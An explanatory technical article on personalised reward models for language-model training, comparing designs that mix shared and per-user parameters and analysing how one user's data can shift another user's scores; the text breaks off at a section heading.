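# Personalised Reward Models with Shared and Per-User Parameters, and the Limits on Interference Between Users

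## Reward models and the problem with one score for everyone

A reward model is a function, in current practice a neural network, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, which is higher for answers that people are more likely to prefer. Developers use this score to train language models. An ordinary reward model returns the same score whoever the user is, while a personalised one returns different scores for different users by combining shared and per-user parameters. Developers fit the shared parameters on all users' data and use them for everyone, and they fit each set of per-user parameters to one user and use it only for that user. The shared parameters make personalisation practical, but they also mean that one user's data can interfere with another user's scores.

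Reward models became widely used through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the success of ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect people's preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they score the language model's answers with the reward model and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, and developers can reward correctness directly when a program can check the answer. Lambert places RLHF in the part of training that deals with style and with "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify", and people probably differ on both.

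*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Lipton and Leqi, 2024) describes two ways to use a reward model's scores. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. In proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, training changes the language model to increase the expected score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Best-of-N depends only on which answer scores highest, so an error that preserves the order of the scores does no harm there, but it can still affect reinforcement learning, which also depends on the size of the gaps between scores.

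### Fitting scores to comparisons

The raw data are comparisons, each of them one user's choice between two answers to the same prompt. People often find it easier to choose than to assign a number, and they choose more reliably, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. To get from choices to numbers, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write x for the prompt, y and y′ for the two answers, and r(x, y) for the score. Then

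P(y preferred to y′ given x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. It maps 0 to one half, large positive numbers to values near 1, and large negative numbers to values near 0. The difference inside σ is called the margin, and its sign determines the predicted choice.

Suppose a short answer scores 2.0 and a long one 0.8. The margin is 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 0.77, so the model predicts that the short answer wins 77% of the time. Fitting means choosing the parameters that make the observed choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the sum of −ln P over all comparisons. If the user chose the short answer, this comparison adds 0.26 to the sum; if the user chose the long one, it adds 1.46. Each comparison pulls on the margin with a strength equal to the probability the model gave to the answer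 the user did not choose, which is 0.23 in the first case and 0.77 in the second. Choices that the model gave a low probability therefore move the parameters most, and choices that it predicted with confidence hardly move them.

Only the gap between scores enters the formula, so scores of 12.0 and 10.8 give the same 77 per cent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this property invariance to additive shifts. A score therefore does not measure quality in absolute terms, and it makes sense to test a reward model by how well it predicts choices that were not used to fit it. Similarly, *PerSPL* (2026), which studies personalised models trained on few labelled comparisons, requires scores to be comparable within each user but not across users. A 3 for one person and a 1 for another do not mean that the first person is more satisfied.

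### A comparison as a yes-or-no classification

Developers usually build a reward model by replacing the part of a pretrained language model that predicts the next word with a linear layer. The rest of the model turns the prompt x and answer y into a feature vector φ(x, y) of d numbers. The linear layer has a vector w of d weights. The score is the inner product of the two vectors, r(x, y) = ⟨w, φ(x, y)⟩, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

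With d = 3, let the weights be (0.8, −0.4, 0.5). Let the short answer have the feature vector (2, 1, 1.6) and the long one (1, 1, 0.8). The scores come out at 1.6 − 0.4 + 0.8 = 2.0 and 0.8 − 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, as before. Now subtract first. The difference vector z = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′) is (1, 0, 0.8), and its inner product with the weights is 0.8 + 0 + 0.4 = 1.2, the margin. The second feature has dropped out, because the two answers do not differ in it. For any linear layer

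r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = ⟨w, φ(x, y)⟩ − ⟨w, φ(x, y′)⟩ = ⟨w, z⟩.

Each comparison is now a single point z with a label, +1 if the user chose y and −1 if the user chose y′, and the task is to find weights w for which ⟨w, z⟩ has the right sign. This is binary classification, and with the Bradley–Terry probabilities it is ordinary logistic regression without a constant term. The order of the two answers doesn't matter, because swapping them flips both z and the label. Results about linear classifiers therefore apply to reward models as long as the features stay fixed. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), Springall made ability a linear combination of features in 1973, and Bockenholt treated the model as a special logistic regression in 1988.

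They carry over, along with a way to measure how much an error in the weights can change a prediction. The length, or norm, of a vector w, written ‖w‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute value of an inner product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths. Suppose the weights in use are w + e instead of w, because there was too little data or something else overwrote part of them. The margin becomes ⟨w, z⟩ + ⟨e, z⟩. The predicted choice can flip only if ⟨e, z⟩ has the opposite sign to ⟨w, z⟩ and is at least as large in absolute value. The absolute value of ⟨e, z⟩ is at most ‖e‖ ‖z‖. In the example ‖z‖ is about 1.28, so no error vector shorter than 0.93 can overturn a margin of 1.2. Most longer ones will not either, since they would have to point almost exactly opposite to z.

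If the shared network computes z + δ instead of z, the margin for a user with weights w is off by ⟨w, δ⟩. The same error in the features may therefore be harmless to one user and serious for another.

### What one score loses

A single reward model has one vector w for the whole population. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer the first answer and 49% the second. A system that cannot tell users apart can always give the first answer, which leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, or it can give each answer in proportion to how many people prefer it, which leaves everyone unhappy about half the time.

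Barreto and colleagues turn this into a guessing game. A player picks one of two answers, chance then draws a user, and the player wins if that user prefers the answer picked. Let p(h) be the probability that user h prefers y, and let E denote the average over users. A player who must pick before the user is known can do no better than back the favourite of the population, and wins with probability max(E p(h), 1 − E p(h)). A player who picks after learning who the user is can back that user's own favourite, and wins with probability E max(p(h), 1 − p(h)). The inequality is

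E max(p(h), 1 − p(h)) ≥ max(E p(h), 1 − E p(h)).

The inequality holds because, for every user, the larger of p(h) and 1 − p(h) is at least as large as either of them, and averaging over users preserves this. The two sides are equal when all users lean the same way, even if some lean more strongly than others.

The pooled percentage doesn't determine how much the second player gains from knowing the user. In the 51/49 split, if 51% of people always choose y and 49% always choose y′, knowing the user raises the chance of winning from 0.51 to 1. If every person chooses y with probability 0.51, knowing the user doesn't help. If half the people choose y with probability 0.90 and the other half with probability 0.12, the average is still 0.51, but knowing the user raises the chance of winning to 0.89. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled data assigns the same margin in all three cases, ln(0.51/0.49),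 or about 0.04.

Li and colleagues prove that a single reward model, if flexible enough, reproduces the share of annotators who chose each answer in a pair. They call this majority voting, which describes how the scores are used better than how they are fitted. The 0.04 accurately reflects a near tie, but best-of-N sampling returns the higher-scoring answer every time. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the limiting case, in which one user prefers a formal answer, another prefers a casual one, and the shared scores are nearly equal, which serves neither user.

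A pooled score fits the minority worse than the majority. If the majority makes up a fraction q of the population, the pooled probability of preferring y differs from the majority's true probability by (1 − q) times the gap between the two groups, and from the minority's by q times the gap. With a gap of 0.7 and a 60/40 split, the errors are 0.28 and 0.42; at 90/10 they are 0.07 and 0.63. Li and colleagues state the general result that the minority's misfit grows with the size of the majority. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, adds that someone can be in the minority on formality, detail and communication style at once, and that a few thousand annotators may represent billions of users.

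A single score can still be appropriate in some cases. Li and colleagues allow that it may be reasonable to assume uniform preferences on topics such as factuality and safety. Barreto and colleagues show that when users agree, a model that can distinguish between them cannot achieve lower error than a single-score model, and may need more data to match it.

### Why each user cannot have a separate model

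Fitting a separate reward model for each user, with nothing shared, would make interference between users impossible, but most people provide too little data for this. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) tested this approach as a baseline in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, using preferences simulated by a language model. The baseline needed over 500 comparisons from a single user to reach full performance. Their own method, which builds each user's score as a weighted sum of a few shared functions, needed about one twenty-fifth as many.

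Real users supply far fewer than 500. PRISM is a dataset of conversations between people and language models that records the participants' own preferences. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) dropped the participants with the fewest dialogues in *One Adapts to Any*, which left 1,287 people with about six dialogues each. The classification view shows why six is too few. If six difference vectors are linearly independent and the model has thousands of weights, some weight vector fits any pattern of six choices perfectly, even if the choices were made by coin toss. A perfect fit to a user's data therefore gives almost no information about that user's next choice.

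Storage is the other objection to separate models, but it is weaker than it looks because each user's model can be stored as a small add-on to a shared network. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) trains add-ons of about 4.6 million parameters per user. At two bytes per parameter, a million users would need 9.2 terabytes. Full copies of the reward models listed in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, which range from 350 million to 70 billion parameters, would need between 700 and 140,000 terabytes. Storing the add-ons is a real expense, though hardly a prohibitive one for a large company, and Gârbacea counts efficient storage across millions of users among their advantages. The scarcity of data remains a problem, since the experiments in *Test-Time Personalization* used only the 20 or 30 users with the most data, up to several thousand examples each.

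Sharing the whole network and keeping only a final weight vector for each user takes even less storage. With 4,096 weights per user, a million users take up about 8 gigabytes. Hashed storage caps this total by packing all users' weights into one vector of fixed length.

### Users in the training data and new users

A personalised reward model has to predict the choices of both seen and new users. Seen users have comparisons in the training data, and the model has to predict their choices on new prompts and answers, which Barreto and colleagues call intra-user generalisation. Predicting the choices of new users, who contributed nothing to the shared parameters, is inter-user generalisation. Most work on new users assumes that they first supply a few comparisons, as in the few-shot setting of *PerSPL*. Developers can then freeze the shared features and fit only the new user's weights, using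 the logistic regression on difference vectors described above. A user who has supplied nothing can only get a default, and Li and colleagues train a generic user representation for this purpose.

Interference affects seen and new users differently. A seen user's comparisons helped shape the shared features, in competition with everyone else's. A new user gets features that were learned from other people's disagreements and are already fixed. If those features leave out a trait the new user cares about, no choice of per-user weights can add it.

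So far, the measured benefit of personalisation on real data is small. Cai and colleagues randomly split users into seen and new halves 20 times, and compared several personalised methods with a single Bradley–Terry model for everybody. On PRISM, the single model predicted 64.3% of seen users' choices and 64.2% of new users'. Most of the earlier personalised methods did no better, and two that give each user separate parameters did worse, at 61 to 63%. Cai and colleagues' own method reached 65.3% and 65.2%, but part of the gain comes from a newer underlying model. With the older one, its lead over the single model was about half a percentage point. Shenfeld and colleagues found much larger gains over a single model, using simulated users designed to disagree. PRISM participants may disagree less than those simulated users, or six dialogues may be too few to reveal how they disagree, and accuracy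 figures alone are not enough to tell which.

Averages also don't show how errors are spread across users. In the same experiments on PRISM, the proposed method was right on only about 38% of comparisons for the worst-served tenth of users, which is below chance. Some of that is selection, because when users are ranked by accuracy on a handful of comparisons, some will be at the bottom through bad luck. Some of it may be because the parameters were fitted mostly to other users. How much can't be determined from an average over users, and a guarantee for an individual has to concern that individual's own margins. How much does sharing parameters harm the predictions for each user, and is there a bound on that harm?

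## Ways to combine shared and per-user parameters

How much sharing can harm a user depends on what the users share, because each design lets one user's data affect another user's score in a different way. Developers can share a complete weight vector and add a correction for each user, or share only the features and give each user a short list of weights. They can also put the per-user parameters inside the network, or train a procedure that estimates a user's parameters from a few comparisons.

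### A global weight vector plus a personal correction

In the simplest design, all users share a global weight vector w₀, and each user u has a personal correction wᵤ. With a feature vector φ(x, y) that stays fixed, the score is

rᵤ(x, y) = ⟨w₀ + wᵤ, φ(x, y)⟩.

The margin is the sum of a global margin ⟨w₀, z⟩ and a personal margin ⟨wᵤ, z⟩. The system stores d numbers for each user, where d is the length of the feature vector. A new user starts with wᵤ = 0, which gives the global margin, and wᵤ moves away from zero as the user's comparisons come in.

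Theodoros Evgeniou and Massimiliano Pontil proposed this form in 2004 in *Regularized Multi-Task Learning*, where a task plays the part that a user plays here. They worked with support vector machines, another kind of linear classifier, but the idea carries over to the Bradley–Terry loss. Developers then choose w₀ and all the wᵤ to minimise

Σ −ln P(observed choice) + (λ/2) Σᵤ ‖wᵤ‖² + (μ/2) ‖w₀‖².

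The first sum runs over all comparisons from all N users, and λ and μ are positive numbers that the developers set.

Without the two penalties, the split between global and personal would be arbitrary. One could add any vector to w₀, subtract it from every wᵤ and leave every score as it was. The penalties pick out one split. Write vᵤ = w₀ + wᵤ for user u's complete vector, hold all the vᵤ fixed, and look for the w₀ that makes the penalties smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

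w₀ = λN / (λN + μ) × (the average of the vᵤ).

When μ is small compared with λN, w₀ is almost exactly the average of the users' complete vectors, and wᵤ is user u's deviation from that average. The shared parameters therefore represent what the average user wants, and the penalty on wᵤ discourages deviations from it. A very large λ forces every wᵤ to zero, leaving one model for everybody. As λ falls towards zero, w₀ also shrinks to zero, leaving N separate models.

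The earlier example, with a margin of 1.2 in favour of the short answer and a difference vector of squared length 1.64, shows what λ does in between. Suppose one user picks the long answer in n such comparisons, and hold w₀ fixed. The best correction points directly away from z, and the user's margin M solves

M = 1.2 − 1.64 (n/λ) σ(M).

λ sets how much evidence a user has to supply before the model departs from the majority. M reaches zero when n is about 1.46λ, so the predicted choice switches to the long answer after two comparisons with λ = 1 and after 15 with λ = 10. With λ = 10, a user who has supplied six comparisons, all for the long answer, still has a margin of 0.57 in favour of the short one.

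Users with few comparisons also have little influence on w₀. The penalty keeps their complete vectors close to w₀, so including them in the average barely changes it. The users with the most data therefore largely determine w₀ and, through it, the vectors of everyone else.

Barreto and colleagues tested a similar design as a baseline. They trained a reward model built on Gemma, a small open language model from Google, on everyone's pooled choices, then fine-tuned only its final layer for each new user. Fine-tuning has no explicit penalty, but a short run from shared starting weights has a similar effect because the weights cannot move far.

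Barreto and colleagues used synthetic users. They defined 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and gave each user a like or a dislike for every property, which allows 8,192 different users. The prompts and answers came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with about 61,000 training pairs. After ten comparisons from each of 500 new users, the fine-tuned layer predicted 62.9% of their choices on test pairs. The single model predicted 62.6%, so the personal correction added only 0.3 percentage points.

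Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned without telling users apart do not capture what users disagree about. That is plausible, but fine-tuning also had to set the layer's 1,024 weights from ten comparisons, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes. Hashed-weight sharing keeps the score w₀ + wᵤ and changes only how the system stores the weights, so it has both problems.

### Shared features with a short weight vector for each user

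If features trained on pooled choices miss the disagreements, developers can train the features and the personal weights together and keep the weight vectors short. Barreto and colleagues' reward-feature model does this with the score

rᵤ(x, y) = ⟨wᵤ, φ_θ(x, y)⟩.

Here θ is the set of parameters, shared by all users, of the network that computes the features. There is no w₀, so wᵤ is now the user's whole weight vector. Its length, d, is small (32 in the main comparisons). For training, each comparison needs an anonymous label that shows which comparisons came from the same person. For a new user, developers freeze θ and fit only wᵤ by logistic regression.

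On the same synthetic users, the reward-feature model predicted 70.5% of choices correctly when given the same ten comparisons from each new user. Accuracy rose to 76.6% with 30 comparisons and 79.0% with 90. It was only 54.8% with one comparison and 58.9% with five, both below the single model's 62.6%. This is probably because the model lacks w₀, which would give users with little data a sensible default.

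The number of features, d, now has much of the effect that λ had before. Barreto and colleagues warn that if d and the network are too large, the model may in effect become a separate reward model for each training user. If d is too small, the features cannot express everything people disagree about. A second experiment gives some evidence that the features carry over to real tastes. It used publicly available reward models, each trained on many people's choices, in place of users. Barreto and colleagues left out one model at a time as the new user and kept only pairs on which at least three of the models disagreed with the majority. With 50 comparisons for the new user, the reward-feature model matched or beat the single model in most cases.

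Shenfeld and colleagues independently arrived at the same score and called their version PReF (personalisation via reward factorisation). Their contribution is in how to fit it. The score is a product of the weights and the features, both unknown, so the scores do not determine either one uniquely. For any invertible matrix R, multiplying the features by R and the weights by the inverse transpose of R leaves every score unchanged. The training problem also has many local optima, and the models Shenfeld and colleagues trained from random starting points varied widely in quality.

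Shenfeld and colleagues begin with a table of choices that has one row for each user and one column for each pair of answers. Singular value decomposition, which approximates a matrix by the product of two thin ones, supplies the starting weights and features. Ordinary training then refines them, with a penalty on ‖wᵤ‖², the squared size of each user's weights. This works only if many users judge the same pairs. PRISM participants each judged answers from their own conversations, so they had a language model fill in enough simulated choices to give 50 users' preferences for each prompt.

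The penalty in PReF resembles the one on personal corrections in the w₀ + wᵤ design, but it pulls a user's weights towards zero, where all answers score the same, instead of pulling the user towards the average. While the features are still being trained, doubling them and halving the weights cuts the penalty to a quarter without changing the scores. Something else, such as a limit on training time or on the size of the network's parameters, therefore has to keep the features from growing. This problem does not arise when fitting weights for new users, because the features are then fixed.

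PReF also chooses which questions to ask a new user. It looks for a pair of answers whose difference vector points in the direction the user's earlier choices revealed least about. With questions chosen this way, 15 comparisons gave the same accuracy as more than 40 with random questions. In these tests, using more than six features added little with 40 comparisons per user.

Shenfeld and colleagues then tested features learned from simulated users on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer chose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. The researchers used the first 15 choices to fit the weights. In the last 15, volunteers chose between a personalised answer and an ordinary one from GPT-4o. They preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is evidence that features learned from simulated users can transfer to real people. It does not show how much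 of the gain came from personalisation, because no volunteers saw answers picked by a single shared reward model.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) also uses the inner product but requires the entries of wᵤ to be non-negative and add up to 1. Each user's score is then a weighted average of d shared scores. With two shared functions that give margins of 3 and −1 on some pair, every user's margin on that pair lies between −1 and 3. Because weights cannot be negative, the model needs separate shared functions for users who like long answers and users who dislike them.

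In their experiments, Bose and colleagues do not retrain the network. They take a vector e(x, y) of 4,096 numbers from an existing reward model and learn a matrix A, with d rows and 4,096 columns, that turns it into d scores:

rᵤ(x, y) = ⟨wᵤ, A e(x, y)⟩ = ⟨Aᵀwᵤ, e(x, y)⟩.

In the second form, each user still has 4,096 effective weights, Aᵀwᵤ, but these can only be a combination of the d rows of A. With d = 32 and 1,000 users, the system stores about 163,000 numbers, compared with 4.1 million if each user had a full weight vector, but every user's weights depend on the same A.

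Bose and colleagues simulated 1,000 seen and 1,000 new users for PersonalLLM, a dataset in which ten reward models scored each answer. In the most diverse setting, with nine comparisons from each new user, LoRe predicted 93.3% of new users' choices, compared with 86.4% for a single model. But the test suits LoRe unusually well because each simulated user's score was a weighted average of the ten reward models' scores, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, which is the form LoRe assumes.

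LoRe's gains were smaller on Reddit TL;DR, a collection of people's choices between two summaries of a Reddit post. Bose and colleagues used 20 annotators for training and treated 20 others as new users with 50 comparisons each. When each training annotator supplied 100 comparisons, LoRe predicted 66.2% of the new annotators' choices and the single model predicted 60.0%. With 150 comparisons per training annotator, the figures were 66.7% and 64.3%, so LoRe's lead fell from 6.2 to 2.4 percentage points.

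The reported gap on PRISM for new users is ten percentage points (71.0% against 61.0%), from fewer than four comparisons per person. Cai and colleagues split PRISM in nearly the same way, and none of the personalised methods they tested had a lead close to that size. Such a large gain from so little data needs independent confirmation.

### Preference points

An inner product with fixed features can only express "more is better" or "less is better". If length were the only feature, every user would want either the longest answer or the shortest. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead places each user at a preference point and lets the score fall with distance from it. The psychologist Clyde Coombs published this idea in 1950. A user whose point lies at 200 words ranks a 200-word answer above both a 100-word and a 400-word one.

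The points come from d shared prototypes p₁, …, p_d. User u has d non-negative weights that add up to 1, and the user's point aᵤ is the weighted average of the prototypes. In the version called PAL-A, a shared network f maps both answers and points into a common space. Chen and colleagues call the squared distance in that space the reward, although smaller values are better. With the sign reversed, so that higher is better, the score is

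rᵤ(x, y) = −‖f(x, y) − f(aᵤ)‖².

Write F and F′ for the mapped vectors of the two answers. When one multiplies out the squares, the term ‖f(aᵤ)‖² cancels and the margin becomes

(‖F′‖² − ‖F‖²) + 2⟨F − F′, f(aᵤ)⟩.

The bracket on the left is the same for every user, and the rest is an inner product between a difference vector and a personal vector. PAL-A therefore has a global part and a personal part, like w₀ + wᵤ, and the global part allows a preference for the middle. A reward-feature model could do the same by learning both length and squared length as features.

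In PAL-B, the other version, user u's preference depends on the prompt. The score is Σₖ wᵤₖ ⟨f(y), gₖ(x)⟩, where each shared function gₖ turns the prompt into a prototype. Since each ⟨f(y), gₖ(x)⟩ is a shared score, PAL-B is a special case of LoRe, as Bose and colleagues point out. Both versions store d numbers for each user, and developers add a new user by fitting them with everything else frozen. Before the new user has made any comparisons, the average of the seen users' numbers can serve as a default.

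The weighted average also limits which users PAL can serve. If the prototypes are at 100 and 300 words, the closest it can get to a user who wants 500 words is 300. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL does not generalise to users outside the region the prototypes span, and suggest adding prototypes over time.

Their main text experiment used a version of Reddit TL;DR in which summary length determines users' choices, with a majority preferring the longer summary and a minority the shorter one. With two prototypes and ten comparisons from each new user, PAL predicted 91.6% of new users' choices, against 55.3% for the method of Li and colleagues. Most of that gap arises because Li and colleagues' method ignores the ten comparisons and gives every new user the same generic representation, while PAL only has to work out which of two groups a user belongs to. On seen users, the two methods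 were close, at 92.8% and 91.0%.

Tests with real choices are less encouraging. On Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices between generated images, PAL beat earlier models even when it used a single prototype, so the improvement did not depend on personalisation. Chen and colleagues suspect that strict instructions to annotators had removed most of the disagreement. To create disagreement, they added colour filters to the images and simulated one group of users who prefer red tones and another who prefer blue. In the version with the most filtered images, PAL reached 95.2% accuracy and a single model 75.4%.

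Other teams reported much weaker results for PAL. On Shenfeld and colleagues' simulated users, PAL scored 56% after five comparisons and 61% after twenty, while PReF scored 77% and 85%. On PRISM, Bose and colleagues measured 70.8% for PAL on seen users but 59.0% on new ones, below the single model. Researchers may tune a rival's method less carefully than their own, so these figures are not a fair test of PAL, but they show how much results can depend on who runs the experiment.

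### Adapters inside the network

In all the designs so far, the personal parameters act after the shared network has done its work. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes it possible to personalise the network itself. It keeps a large weight matrix frozen and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, which are cheap to train and store. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, share one of the two thin matrices between users. For a weight matrix with p rows and q columns, user u's version is

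Θᵤ = Θ₀ + B Wᵤ,

where Θ₀ is the starting matrix, B has p rows and k columns and is the same for everyone, and Wᵤ has k rows and q columns and belongs to user u. The score is the output of the whole network when it runs with these matrices. The columns of B are the directions in which any user's network may depart from Θ₀, and Wᵤ determines how far this user's network goes in each of them.

The system stores kq numbers per user for each adapted matrix. With p = q = 4,096 and k = 8, that is 32,768 numbers, half as many as a separate adapter would need and about 0.2% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. It is still about a thousand times as many as the 32 weights of a reward-feature model, and a real network has many such matrices.

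Liu and colleagues tested the method, which they call P-ShareLoRA, on the five Reddit TL;DR annotators with the most comparisons, using 5,373 comparisons from each for training. On Llama-3 8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, the best variant correctly predicted 74.65% of held-out choices, compared with 73.25% for the best competing method. On the older GPT-J 6B, the best variant predicted 66.93% and the best competing method 66.13%. With 6,190 test comparisons, each percentage has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the 0.8-point lead on GPT-J could easily be chance.

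Only two variants beat the competing methods on both networks. Both first trained one adapter on everybody's data and then trained personal ones, so each user starts from a common solution, as in the w₀ + wᵤ design. The experiment tested only users who were in the training data. Developers could add a new user by freezing B and fitting a new Wᵤ, but Wᵤ has tens of thousands of parameters, and a handful of comparisons would be too little data to fit them well.

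Choi, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *CoPL*, avoid storing an adapter for every user. Their network has one adapter that everybody uses and M further adapters, called experts, which groups of users share. Each weight matrix for user u becomes

Θᵤ = Θ₀ + AₛBₛ + gᵤ AᵢBᵢ,

where AₛBₛ is the common adapter, AᵢBᵢ is the expert chosen for user u, and gᵤ is a number between 0 and 1. A small shared network makes the choice. It takes the user's embedding, a vector that represents the user's tastes, gives each expert a rating and selects the one with the highest rating. The embedding is all that the system needs to store for a user.

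The embeddings come from an earlier stage of training, which treats users and answers as points in a network. Positive links join each user to the answers they chose, and negative links join them to the answers they rejected. A graph neural network then repeatedly updates each user's embedding from those of the linked answers, and each answer's embedding from those of the linked users. After a few rounds, two users who never judged the same answer can influence each other's embeddings through a third user who has answers in common with both. Choi and colleagues use this method to deal with sparse data, and it means that each user's embedding already mixes data from many people.

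CoPL fits no parameters for a new user and can represent them only as a weighted average of existing users' embeddings. It averages over training users connected to the new user by a chain of positive links, giving more weight to those whose predicted preferences better match the new user's few choices.

Choi and colleagues tested CoPL on 10,000 simulated users with about 8 or 16 comparisons each. The users fell into two or four groups, and each group cared about a single quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. They report that CoPL predicted choices better than earlier personalised reward models for both seen and new users. Their reference oracle reached only 64.5% on the two-group data with the smaller network, which left little room for large differences between models. Groups of thousands of users with identical priorities are also the best case for a method that shares information between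 users.

### Learning how to adapt

Most of these designs fit a new user's parameters with a general-purpose method such as logistic regression. Developers can also train the adaptation procedure itself. Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues published in 2024, uses a shared encoder Q for this. The encoder is a network that takes a user's set of comparisons Dᵤ and returns a vector, and a second shared network R computes the score from it:

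rᵤ(x, y) = R(e(x, y), Q(Dᵤ)).

Adding a user takes one run of the encoder and storage for one vector, but extra data may not help much. On Shenfeld and colleagues' simulated users, VPL scored 78% after five comparisons and PReF scored 77%. Between ten and twenty comparisons, VPL stayed at 80% while PReF rose from 83% to 85%. Bose and colleagues also observed that VPL's vectors hardly changed with more comparisons. Logistic regression keeps adjusting the weights to fit new data, whereas a trained encoder makes only the adjustments it learned from the users it was trained on.

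Meta Reward Modeling (Cai et al., January 2026) still fits weights to each user, but it also trains the starting point for that fit. The score is again a weighted sum of shared functions. To find a user's weights, the system starts from shared weights w₀ and takes a few gradient steps on that user's comparisons. During training, developers do this for each user in the training data, test the resulting weights on other comparisons from the same user, and adjust the shared parameters to reduce the error on those other comparisons. Users whose preferences the model predicts poorly count more in this adjustment.

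One gradient step on a comparison moves the margin towards the user's choice by the product of the step size, ‖z‖² and the probability the model gave to the rejected answer. In the running example, suppose a new user picks the long answer when the starting margin favours the short one by 1.2. With a step size of 0.5, the margin falls to 0.57 after one step, 0.05 after two and −0.37 after three, when the predicted choice switches. The number of steps thus plays the same role as λ, so a system that stops after two steps still predicts the majority's answer. However, w₀ represents the average user in the penalty design, while in Meta Reward Modeling it only has to be a starting point from which a few steps lead to good weights for most people.

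This method only slightly outperformed a single model on PRISM. A good starting point cannot make up for information missing from six dialogues.

P-TTT, a method from September 2026, trains separate fast weights for each user at test time. Fast weights are a small set of parameters that a system keeps updating while it is in use, unlike slow weights, which stay fixed after training. As in Meta Reward Modeling, each user's data train parameters that are used only for that user.

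The alternative is to keep all the parameters fixed and put the user's history in the prompt. One shared network takes the user's past choices as text, along with the new prompt and answer, and outputs a score. The system stores text instead of weights for each user, and a new user requires no training. When Barreto and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two leading models of 2024, ten of a synthetic user's choices, both models predicted the next choice at chance level.

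Part of the reason may be that the synthetic users cared about odd things, such as the number of adverbs. Barreto and colleagues therefore tried a user who always prefers the more helpful answer. Gemini was right 63.4% of the time without examples and 62.0% with ten. It seems to have judged the answers by its own standards and ignored the examples. Newer models may well do better, but text in a prompt may not affect a score, whereas a fitted weight always does.

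Developers can also replace the raw history with a summary. PRISM participants described how they wanted a model to behave, and Shenfeld and colleagues gave these descriptions to the language model as instructions. A simulated judge preferred the resulting answers to unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time. PReF reached 76.7% after five comparisons and 80.2% after ten, so a few choices were more useful than people's own descriptions of what they want. PLUS trains a language model to write the summary and rewards summaries that help a reward model predict the user's choices. A user can read and correct such a summary, which is hardly possible with a list of 32 weights. However, the model that writes the summaries is shared, and it learns what to include from all users' data.

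### From one user's data to another user's score

For LoRe, one can calculate the effect of one user's choice on another user's margin directly. Take one training step on a comparison by user u. Let ε be the vector e of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and let q be the probability that the model gave to the rejected answer. With step size η, the step adds η q wᵤεᵀ to the shared matrix A. For another user v and another pair of answers with difference ε′, the margin changes by

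η q ⟨wᵤ, wᵥ⟩ ⟨ε, ε′⟩.

The effect is therefore large when the two users have similar weights and the two pairs differ in similar ways. With weights (0.8, 0.2) for u and (0.1, 0.9) for v, the inner product is 0.26, compared with 0.68 for u with itself. On the same pair of answers, u's choice therefore moves v's margin 38% as far as u's own and in the same direction, even though the two users have nearly opposite priorities. Because LoRe's weights are never negative, a user's choice can, through A, move other users' margins on that pair towards that choice or leave them unchanged, but it can't move them the other way. Bose and colleagues divide each user's loss by the number of comparisons, which at least stops users with many comparisons from dominating A.

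In a reward-feature model, weights can be negative, so a choice by user u can move user v's score in the opposite direction to u's. This is right if u and v have opposite tastes, but harmful if their weights only look opposed because v has supplied too little data.

Once developers freeze the shared parameters, a new user's comparisons affect nobody else until the next round of training. In the table, φ, e and f are vectors computed from the prompt and the answer.

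| Design | Score for user u | Stored for each user | Route for other users' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global weights plus correction | ⟨w₀ + wᵤ, φ⟩ | d numbers, often thousands | The global weights w₀ |
| Reward-feature model, PReF | ⟨wᵤ, φ⟩ with learned features | d numbers, in practice about 6 to 32 | The network that computes the features |
| LoRe | ⟨wᵤ, Ae⟩, weights non-negative with sum 1 | d numbers | The matrix A |
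| PAL-A | −‖f − f(aᵤ)‖² | d numbers | The map f and the prototypes |
| P-ShareLoRA | Output of a network with matrices Θ₀ + BWᵤ | kq numbers per adapted matrix | The matrix B, and any adapter first trained on everyone |
| CoPL | Output of a network with a common adapter and one expert | One embedding | The adapters, the choice of expert and the embeddings, which mix linked users' data |
| VPL | R(e, Q(Dᵤ)) | One vector | The encoder Q and the network R |
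| Meta Reward Modeling | ⟨wᵤ, φ⟩, with wᵤ a few steps from w₀ | d numbers | The shared functions and the starting weights |
| P-TTT | Output of a network with user-specific fast weights | The fast weights | The slow weights |
| History or summary in the prompt, including PLUS | Output of a shared network that also receives the text | Text | The network that computes the score and, in PLUS, the model that writes the summary |

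## Storing every user's weights in one hashed vector

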